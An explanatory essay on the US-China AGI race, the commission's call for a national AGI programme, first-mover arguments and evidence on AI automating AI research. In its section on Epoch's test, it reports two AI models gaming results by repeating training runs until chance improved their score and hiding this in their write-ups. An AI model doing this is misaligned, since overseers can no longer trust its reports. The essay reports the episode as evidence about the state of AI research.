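# The US-China AGI race and the case for a Manhattan Project-style national programme

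## The argument in five steps

Many officials, executives and analysts in Washington describe artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China. On this view, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain an economic and military advantage that the other cannot easily undo. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. The case for such a crash programme, which the government would fund and direct, depends on several separate claims about the technology, about China and about what governments do well.

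### Terms and background

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences affect the argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. These include writing, programming and analysing data, but not physical work such as laying bricks. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a higher standard, at the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The Commission's own definition, in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), combines two standards. It describes AGI as "as good as or better than human capabilities" and says it would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system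 that met the second standard would be artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything.

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which the developer's software adjusts repeatedly during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft matters a good deal in this debate. Training and running models takes compute, which means chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Frontier laboratories are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

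In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Developers' methods for keeping the models on their intended goals are still imperfect. How far the models fall short of AGI depends on the definition of AGI.

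The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make enormously powerful bombs and that German physicists were already studying the metal. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a US Department of Energy history, Roosevelt reacted cautiously, and the full-scale programme began only in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army ran it and put its plants at remote sites, partly for secrecy. Most Americans learned of it only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945; Japan surrendered within days. Germany never built a bomb, and according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several of the project's scientists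 later decided that mistaken estimates of foreign progress had made their work less cautious.

### The premises

Laid out in order, the case for doing something similar with AGI has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers can build AGI within years, and a concentrated effort would bring it sooner.
2. The first country to have AGI gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. China is pursuing AGI and could get there first.
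4. The United States can race without losing control of the systems it builds or provoking something worse.
5. A national programme would do better than private companies together with other policies.

Therefore the United States should establish and fund a national AGI programme.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct their opponents' view from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, control of it brings dominance, a nation's security depends on who holds that dominance, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. These assumptions roughly correspond to premises 1 to 3 and explain why a government might want to win. The case for a federal crash programme also requires that the attempt is safe enough and that a programme is the right instrument.

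Premise 1 is partly a forecast and partly a claim about what government money can achieve. Short forecasts are easy to find. In remarks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". But a short forecast does not by itself strengthen the case for a programme. If companies will reach AGI in three years with or without government help, government money will achieve nothing, and if AGI requires an idea nobody has had, the money may achieve very little. The premise needs an obstacle that public money and authority can remove, such as a shortage of electricity or chips.

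The argument for premise 2 is that software is easy to copy, so a country with AGI could use many copies at once to do research and run industries. It would then turn its economic and technological lead into a military one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival.

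Aschenbrenner's term there is superintelligence (ASI), rather than AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also focus on ASI because it makes the clearest case for decisive military advantage. With AGI, they point out, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, whether or not it led in developing it. The key term therefore risks changing meaning halfway through the argument. Near dates are easiest to defend for a modest AGI, while dominance is easiest to defend for ASI, so anyone who combines the two still has to show how quickly AGI would lead to ASI and what a rival could do in the meantime.

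Analysts disagree about premise 3. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, holds that China is pursuing both aims at once, with state support for several routes to AGI. Even if CSET is right, that does not show that China could reach AGI first, and the appropriate policy would differ if China were two years behind rather than two months.

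Premise 4 concerns the risks of trying. A hurried developer may build a system it cannot control. A rival that expects to lose may sabotage or attack the project, or may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. The research organisation RAND has modelled the choice as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and the perceived risks, which include uncontrolled AGI, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and war between great powers. In the model, incentives favour acceleration until states can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Showing that a government has an incentive to race therefore does not show that it can race safely.

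The last premise is that a national programme would work better than the alternatives. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that American technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. A programme would therefore have to supply something they lack, perhaps priority over other buyers for scarce equipment, or security good enough to keep foreign spies away from the model weights. It would also have to work better than cheaper measures, such as an agreement with Beijing or export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment sold to China.

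### Accepting the rivalry, rejecting the programme

None of the five premises follows from the others, so a reader can accept some and reject the rest. Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that ASI would bring decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but they conclude that these assumptions make a race too dangerous. Someone who shares Chan's reading of Beijing can want the United States to compete hard without believing that the competition has a finish line. RAND has published a strategy for "geopolitical advantage" on the way to superintelligence, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter on AI research, summarises as advice to keep all options open. It is a serious response to rivalry that does not rely on a single crash effort. Washington would spend on AI safety, better knowledge of who has how much compute, technology for verifying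 possible agreements, and emergency plans.

Because the conclusion needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change her estimate of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For that chance to exceed 50%, she would need to give each premise about 87%. If she gives 40% to the claim that racing is safe enough and 80% to the other four, the chance drops to 16%.

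Real premises are not independent in that sense, so multiplying the reader's confidence in each can give a total that is too low or too high. If the five premises were either all true or all false, her confidence in all five together would remain at 80%. If each premise were false in a different fifth of the possible cases, one would be false in every case, and her confidence in all five together would be zero.

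The most important link between the steps is probably an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if you expect one, it is more plausible both that AGI is near and that its owner would pull decisively ahead. But an explosion also makes it more likely that nobody stays in control of the result, and a system outside its builder's control gives the builder no advantage. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely rapidly, which is when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest.

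Suppose the invented reader thinks an intelligence explosion is as likely as not. If it happens, she puts 95% on the premise about timing, 95% on the premise about lasting advantage, and only 65% on safety. If it does not happen, she puts 65% on each of timing and advantage and 95% on safety. She leaves the remaining two premises at 80% in both cases, so every premise still averages 80%. Her total is now about 32%, slightly lower than before, because the lower probability of safety in an explosion more than offsets the gain from timing and advantage going together.

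If Chinese laboratories can quickly steal or imitate American models, the claim that China might reach AGI first becomes more plausible, but the same copying weakens the claim that whoever gets there first will stay ahead.

Supporters of a programme can fairly reply to this arithmetic that people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and that even a modest chance of lasting subordination to a hostile state could justify a very expensive precaution. This is a good answer to doubts about timing, since a programme that starts too early mostly wastes money, but a poor one to doubts about safety, because the programme might itself cause a disaster.

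### Three contests under one name

People use "the AI race" for at least three different contests. One is between companies, which compete for customers, researchers and investment. Some of them also openly compete to reach AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the existing race to AGI as one "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". This contest would continue even if China stopped developing AI. A national programme might absorb the competing companies or add another competitor, depending on its design.

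States also compete for a general technological lead, such as better chips, more productive factories and wider exports. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman called preserving such a lead the dominant aim in US politics and argued that it need not include a race to ASI. A country can be ahead in one respect and behind in another for decades. Brookings describes Chinese developers as racing for efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into cars, phones and robots, with less talk of AGI as a turning point in history. China could win much of that competition without coming near AGI.

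The case for a national programme concerns a narrower contest, between states for AGI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. The only suitable goal they find is decisive advantage, because a country that loses a race for anything less may catch up later. It is disputed whether the US and China are in such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to ASI for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors".

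American policy has moved between the contests. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly designed its chip export controls in part to secure a lead in AGI. The Trump administration at first appeared more sceptical of AGI and put more weight on keeping American technology pre-eminent around the world, though it still described the competition as a race with China.

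## The commission's 2024 recommendation and the spread of the race story

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed the national AGI programme, can advise Congress but cannot spend money. Congress created the Commission in 2000, around the time lawmakers were debating permanent normal trade relations with China. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken recounts that Congress approved the trade measures but wanted someone to keep watch on both China and the executive branch. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commissioners, who usually hold six hearings a year and then publish a report of about 800 pages, whose recommendations Congress can ignore. Another commissioner, Leland Miller, told ChinaTalk that a million people in Washington work on today's issues, while the Commission looks for future ones.

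### What the Commission asked for

On 19 November 2024 the Commission published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that funding for AGI was at the top. The short USCC text states a purpose, defines AGI and makes two specific requests.

The programme's stated purpose is "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Racing requires an opponent, so the Commission was already assuming that China was in the race. "Acquiring" is vaguer and could mean either that the government should own an AGI system or only that American companies should build one that federal agencies can buy. Later in the recommendation, the Commission describes the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which private companies could achieve without the government owning a system.

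The first request is for "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally approves money one year at a time, and an agency generally may not promise a supplier money that Congress has not yet approved. Multiyear authority lets the agency commit to several years of purchases. A company can borrow against such a contract to build a data centre or power plant that would be too risky to build for one year's orders. The money would go to existing companies, and the Commission did not propose merging the laboratories or moving their researchers to a government site.

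The second request is that the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can give an order one of two priority ratings, DO or DX. A supplier that cannot deliver everything on time must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary commercial ones. A company that normally sells the item generally has to accept a rated order, and must put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs. The priority therefore passes down the supply chain, from the server to the chip and the cable.

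Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers this quarter and has promised all ten to electricity companies. If a data-centre builder places a DX order for four, the factory still makes only ten, so the electricity companies get six on time and wait for the rest. A DX rating therefore helps when equipment is scarce and other buyers are ahead in the queue, a problem that even a very rich company may be unable to solve with money.

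American law does not bind factories abroad, so a DX rating could not compel chipmakers in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The rating also loses value as more orders carry it. The Pentagon has kept DX for a short list of programmes, such as submarine-launched nuclear missiles. When two DX orders conflict, the supplier prioritises them by required delivery date. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover most of what a data centre contains. AI companies' orders would then take priority over those of hospitals, utilities and most weapons programmes, but the companies would gain little advantage over one another.

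The Commission did not specify a budget, lead agency or safety plan for the AGI programme, or how to decide when it had succeeded. Some of its other recommendations were more detailed. It proposed a task force to improve export controls, with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security adviser. It wanted the White House science office to draw up a supply-chain plan for quantum technology. It also asked for a review of space regulation so that companies could innovate quickly "while maintaining safety as a top priority", but did not attach that condition to its AGI recommendation.

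### The commissioners' reasons

The recommendation appears in Chapter 3 of the USCC's report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries. The Commission argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century. Batteries are an awkward example, because Japanese companies were the first to sell lithium-ion batteries, in the 1990s, yet the Commission itself says China now has a sizable advantage at every stage of the supply chain.

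Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who then also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, gave Reuters a more direct reason: "China is racing towards AGI". He said it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously.

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair at the time, gave fuller answers to Axios in February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. Kuiken said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He said that AI companies would do the work under contract, as contractors had in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

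Kuiken was asked whether DeepSeek had made him feel more urgency. He said that when he first proposed the programme, he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a sensible rule for contingency planning but a weaker reason for a crash programme, because it applies equally to any technology in which China might secretly be ahead. Someone still has to estimate how likely the surprise is and how much harm it would do.

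Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. His preference matters only if one of those governments can control the system, and Axios had asked whether anyone could. On regulation, Schriver said he thought the Trump administration wanted to unleash companies but was not "completely allergic" to rules. He worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

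### Lovely's criticism

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the Commission's report. He mainly argues that the report gives no evidence for Helberg's claim. In its 793 pages, he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely does not claim that China isn't pursuing AGI, but he asks why, if Helberg had solid evidence, the report didn't include it.

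He also lists technical mistakes. The Commission refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, confuses the ChatGPT application with the models that run it, and calls OpenAI, a company, a "closed model". He also says the definition of AGI is inconsistent.

The opening pages of Chapter 3 support Lovely on his main point. The Commission says in its abstract and key findings that China wants to lead the world in science and technology and is developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles, data processing and "cognitive warfare". It does not say there that China is trying to build AGI. It also says the United States leads in AI models and total compute, that it and like-minded countries have the advantage in advanced chips, and that China is having "mixed success". There could still be a race if the United States is ahead, but its lead makes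 the call for a wartime effort harder to explain.

The strongest evidence for Helberg's claim in those pages is historical. China's national programme to build an atomic bomb, Project 596, succeeded in 1964, and large state research programmes later helped produce what was for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. These cases show that China can organise a crash effort once it has chosen a target, but not that it has chosen AGI. CSET and Chan disagree on whether it has, so Helberg may have been right, but the Commission did not give readers what they needed to judge.

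The technical mistakes matter less to the argument, since the commission could misname a chatbot and still be right about Beijing, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of the field checked the text. The muddled definition is a more serious fault because Congress could not tell from it what it was paying for.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further than Lovely in a comment on Lovely's article. He relied on the physicist Steve Hsu, whom he described as a long-time China hawk and who had recently met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Gwern reported that Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, and that the Chinese he met expected to let the Americans spend the money, then catch up within a few years and apply the results more cheaply. Gwern concluded that "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project", and asked what the United States would do with a lead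 of a year or two once its success had shown every other country that AGI was possible.

This is one traveller's impression, reported second-hand, and it predates the DeepSeek success that raised the profile of Chinese AI at home and abroad. But it is more direct evidence about Chinese intentions than Helberg offered. If China was not racing in 2024, an American crash programme of the kind the Commission recommended might persuade it to start.

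### How the race story spread

The race story is older than the Commission's proposal, and what the two countries are said to be racing for has changed. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lovely notes that the plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, only slightly above market forecasts for China made in 2024. That would be ordinary industrial growth, far less than forecasters expect from AGI.

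American readers took the 2030 date as a challenge. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference in November 2017 that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The following year, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. Its final report in 2021 warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. Schmidt's timetable has not held up well so far. In June 2025, RAND's *Full Stack* forecast that China would remain a close second.

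Until this point, most of the talk was about leadership in AI generally. Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, did much to tie the race story to AGI and superintelligence. He made the case for a decisive advantage, and argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the American government would end up running its own project. The Commission made its recommendation five months later. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, chose Helberg for a senior economic post at the State Department, which also gave the story an advocate in the new administration.

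In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan compares the contest to the space race and says the United States must win. But it describes the winner as the country with the largest AI ecosystem, which will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. It has more than 90 measures, including fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Most of these help private companies, and none is a crash programme to build AGI. The administration came closer to the Manhattan Project model in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI for scientific research. Trump's order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project.

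Federal officials therefore adopted the race story without the national programme the Commission had recommended. They can accept that there is a race and conclude that the government should mostly avoid intervening.

### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, and his co-authors argue that companies use the race story to win government contracts and lighter regulation. Much in the public record supports them. When Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, in which the suggested answer to calls to break up Facebook was that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Lovely reports that about a week before the Commission published its report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap".

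In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the Action Plan, asking the federal government to shield AI companies from a patchwork of state laws and protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work. The company wrote that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use the data and American ones could not. That spring, supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI also said that state laws would make America lose the race. The argument failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from a budget bill.

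The evidence on contracts is weaker. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. All four benefit from the belief that national security depends on American AI. But the Pentagon buys useful software from many companies, and it would probably have bought some from these four even if China had no AI industry.

Companies have also used the race story to argue for opposite policies. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports so that China could not catch up. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, argued in 2025 for permission to sell more of them to China so that the world would go on building on American technology. Each policy would have suited the company that proposed it, and accepting that there is a race does not settle which one is right.

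None of this shows that the story is false, since a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Many people in the AI industry clearly believe that AGI is near and that it matters who builds it, and some of them believed this before they had anything to sell. Sceptics can have interests too, as Nvidia does when it plays down the danger of selling chips to China. The Commission's proposal also did not come from a company. Kuiken, who had spent two decades on the staff of Congress, told Axios that he had put the idea to his colleagues himself.

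A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence. American companies' statements about what China intends are weak evidence without Chinese documents, budgets or intelligence to support them. The companies' statements about their own progress deserve more weight because outsiders can test their models.

### The missile gap

Lovely compares the Commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. Politicians and Air Force officers warned that the United States was falling behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies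 had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Lovely says the Soviets actually had four missiles, when the Americans had dozens. Kennedy expanded the American arsenal anyway, and historians commonly cite the resulting imbalance as one reason the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

The comparison is strongest on the quality of the evidence. In both cases, people in Washington made a large claim about a secretive rival with very little evidence, and some of those who repeated it stood to gain from higher spending. The comparison also bears on Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies. The agencies were badly wrong about the missiles at first, as he would expect, but better intelligence eventually exposed the mistake. The Commission could have asked the agencies to find out whether China was trying to build AGI. It did not, although its 2024 list includes requests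 for intelligence studies of Chinese purchases of Iranian oil, signs that China is preparing for war and weak points in China's military industry.

The cases differ in other respects. The Soviets did want intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The Americans misjudged how many they had. With AGI, the dispute is about whether China wants it at all, which satellite photographs cannot show. The alarmists of the 1950s also said that America was behind or soon would be, while the Commission said in 2024 that America was ahead in models and compute and should secure that lead.

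Chinese capabilities are also easier to see than Soviet ones were, at least in part. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so anyone can test the models, but a secret state project could stay hidden.

The missile gap is a reason to distrust confident claims about a secretive rival. But it is weak evidence that there is no rivalry, because by the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

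### The Commission's reports of 2025 and 2026

The Commission's published key recommendations in November 2025 did not include an AGI programme. Its first choice, according to USCC's *Recommendations*, was a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, combining offices now in the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments. The official who briefed reporters told Breaking Defense (2025) that agencies had prioritised the work differently and "operated separately".

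In another key recommendation, the Commission called for tracking technology on controlled AI chips. It also wanted the most powerful chips still legal to export to be available only for rent through the cloud, where the American owner could check customers' identities and report suspicious activity.

One of the ten key recommendations is secret. The public text says only that it relates to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition" and refers members of Congress to a classified annex. The Commission may have repeated the AGI proposal there.

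The Commission publicly applied the reasoning behind that proposal again, this time to quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. It asked Congress to adopt a national goal called "Quantum First", with a 2030 deadline. The Commission "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its best work, and it wrote that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences". This is a more careful version of Kuiken's argument about surprise, because the Commission now says that it is making an assumption. The proposal is also more specific than the AGI one, with a deadline, three fields of application and a new software institute.

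The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026, by which time Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair. Its AI chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's bid to control the whole AI technology chain "from Wafer to Weights". The report makes 30 recommendations, including ten key ones. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes the main proposals on AI, chips and data, which do not include a national AGI programme. The summary does not cover all 30 recommendations, so the Commission may have repeated its call for a programme among the others.

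The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia does describe target Chinese models and the supply of chips. The Commission fears that open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, expose American users to data theft and hacking. It wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone uses these models in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Eight months earlier, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper, had described how cheap, open models were helping Chinese AI spread around the world. In June the Commission had published a glossary for Congress, *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (USCC, 2026), which should help prevent the kind of mistakes Lovely had found.

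UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the Commission found the gap in computing power still significant, mainly because of American export controls. Chinese companies had got round the controls in part by using Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The Commission now wants exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that their sales will not take production capacity that American buyers need, including for memory and for packaging, the step that joins chips together. The DX rating of 2024 addressed the same shortage by giving AI companies priority over other buyers, whereas the 2026 proposal would exclude some Chinese customers.

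## Why being first is thought to decide the outcome

The Commission gave little explanation of how being first to AGI would tip the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei each published a fuller explanation in 2024. They argue that once AI is good enough to do AI research, the research would speed up, and a country that was slightly ahead would soon be far ahead. Its better AI would then give it a stronger economy and better weapons, and the advantage would last.

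### From automated research to an "eternal 1991"

AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so software could do their job. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that developers need to automate only this one job to set off rapid AI progress. They could run millions of copies of the automated researcher, which he thought might make a decade of progress in algorithms (the methods for training and running models) in a year or less.

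The resulting superintelligence would then improve robots, factories and weapons. Aschenbrenner compared the military effect to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology perhaps two or three decades better than Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as lopsided. The comparison is at least consistent with his forecast, since two or three years at ten times the old pace would bring twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

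Amodei was more cautious about speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he expected powerful AI to make fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He rejected the idea that it would transform the world within days, because experiments take time and people and institutions slow things down. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use part of its lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its opponents were better off joining than holding out. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991" (the year the Soviet Union collapsed), in which democracies keep the upper hand.

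A few months later Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether such a world would last. He thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI.

Aschenbrenner's argument requires an overwhelming lead, while Amodei's requires only one large enough to bargain with, which lasts partly because other countries have joined the winning side. Amodei's version is easier to believe, but it depends on diplomacy that a laboratory cannot provide. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, he has since called for a slowdown among frontier laboratories, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump did not. An alliance can safely slow down only if it has some lead to spare or its rivals slow down too.

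The same reasoning applies to companies. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the first company to automate research stands to gain a decisive advantage. Its government would gain that advantage only if it could direct the company.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose the leader is 7 months ahead when its AI starts to speed up research. It then advances at three times its old pace, while the follower's pace stays the same. Over the next 12 months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 36 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 12 months' worth. The lead grows from 7 months to 31, measured at the old pace.

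The follower could instead copy everything the leader does, six months late, by stealing the work, hiring people who know it or training its own models on the leader's outputs. In month 12 the follower would have what the leader had in month 6, so the gap would be what the leader had added since, or 3 × 6 = 18. The gap could not grow beyond 18 unless the leader sped up again or the copying took longer.

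The follower's own AI may also become good enough to speed up its research. If the follower advances at the old pace until it reaches the leader's starting point, it gets there in month 7. By then, the leader is ahead by an amount of progress that would take 21 months at the old pace. If both then advance at the faster pace, the gap stays the same size.

The table shows the gap after 12 months, measured in months of progress at the old pace, for three speeds. The fastest speed matches Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

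| What the follower does | Leader at 2× the old pace | Leader at 3× | Leader at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old pace | 19 | 31 | 115 |
| Speeds up equally on reaching the leader's starting point | 14 | 21 | 70 |
| Copies everything six months late | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Copies everything three months late | 6 | 9 | 30 |

If the follower advances by copying the leader, the gap between them is the leader's pace multiplied by the time copying takes. Doubling that time through secrecy therefore widens the gap as much as doubling the pace. A national programme that doubled the pace of research but let rivals copy it in half the time would leave the gap unchanged. The extra spending would also double the rival's pace, since a follower that copies everything moves as fast as the leader.

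Copying helps the follower less if the acceleration is very large. At ten times the old pace, a follower only three months behind is missing two and a half years of ordinary progress. It will make that progress in three months, so the leader's advantage depends on what the leader can do in that time.

The table also holds the leader's pace constant. In a full intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising, so a fixed delay would mean a widening gap. Improvements might instead become harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect diminishing returns to extra compute and data to help followers stay close, because advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. They also accept that better algorithms could produce still better algorithms and escape that limit for a while.

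### How far AI has automated AI research

Outsiders had little evidence on the first link in the chain until METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Its staff interviewed researchers, examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reports that a combined index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

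METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or because its recent ones are less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models are. The estimate is also limited because the index covers well-specified tasks with checkable answers, where progress is easiest to see.

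Anthropic employees who used the best internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People often overrate such gains, but even if the figure is accurate, models could be improving only twice as fast. For example, AI might help with work that used to take 55% of a project's time, while the rest goes on waiting for training runs and other things that AI does not shorten. Making the assisted work 12 times faster would reduce the project's total time to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, and making it infinitely fast would reduce the total only a little further. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, though its published analysis is incomplete.

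Full automation would need AI that can do research without humans. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. The human method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

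Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for the extra time its technique took, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played down the repetition, so a human would have had to check everything. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still did not match it. This suggests that models have trouble not only coming up with an idea but also making it work.

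Epoch tested one research problem, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", but agents have failed in similar ways elsewhere. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two projects in which agents tackled research questions that human scientists had worked on but not yet published. The agents did the engineering, but the scientists rejected both papers. Benchmarks of AI research mostly use tasks with an obvious measure of success, while researchers also have to decide what is worth measuring.

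Both sets of results can be right. AI now does much of the work in a laboratory where people choose the problems and notice when a result is wrong. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that METR thought the pace could accelerate further by default.

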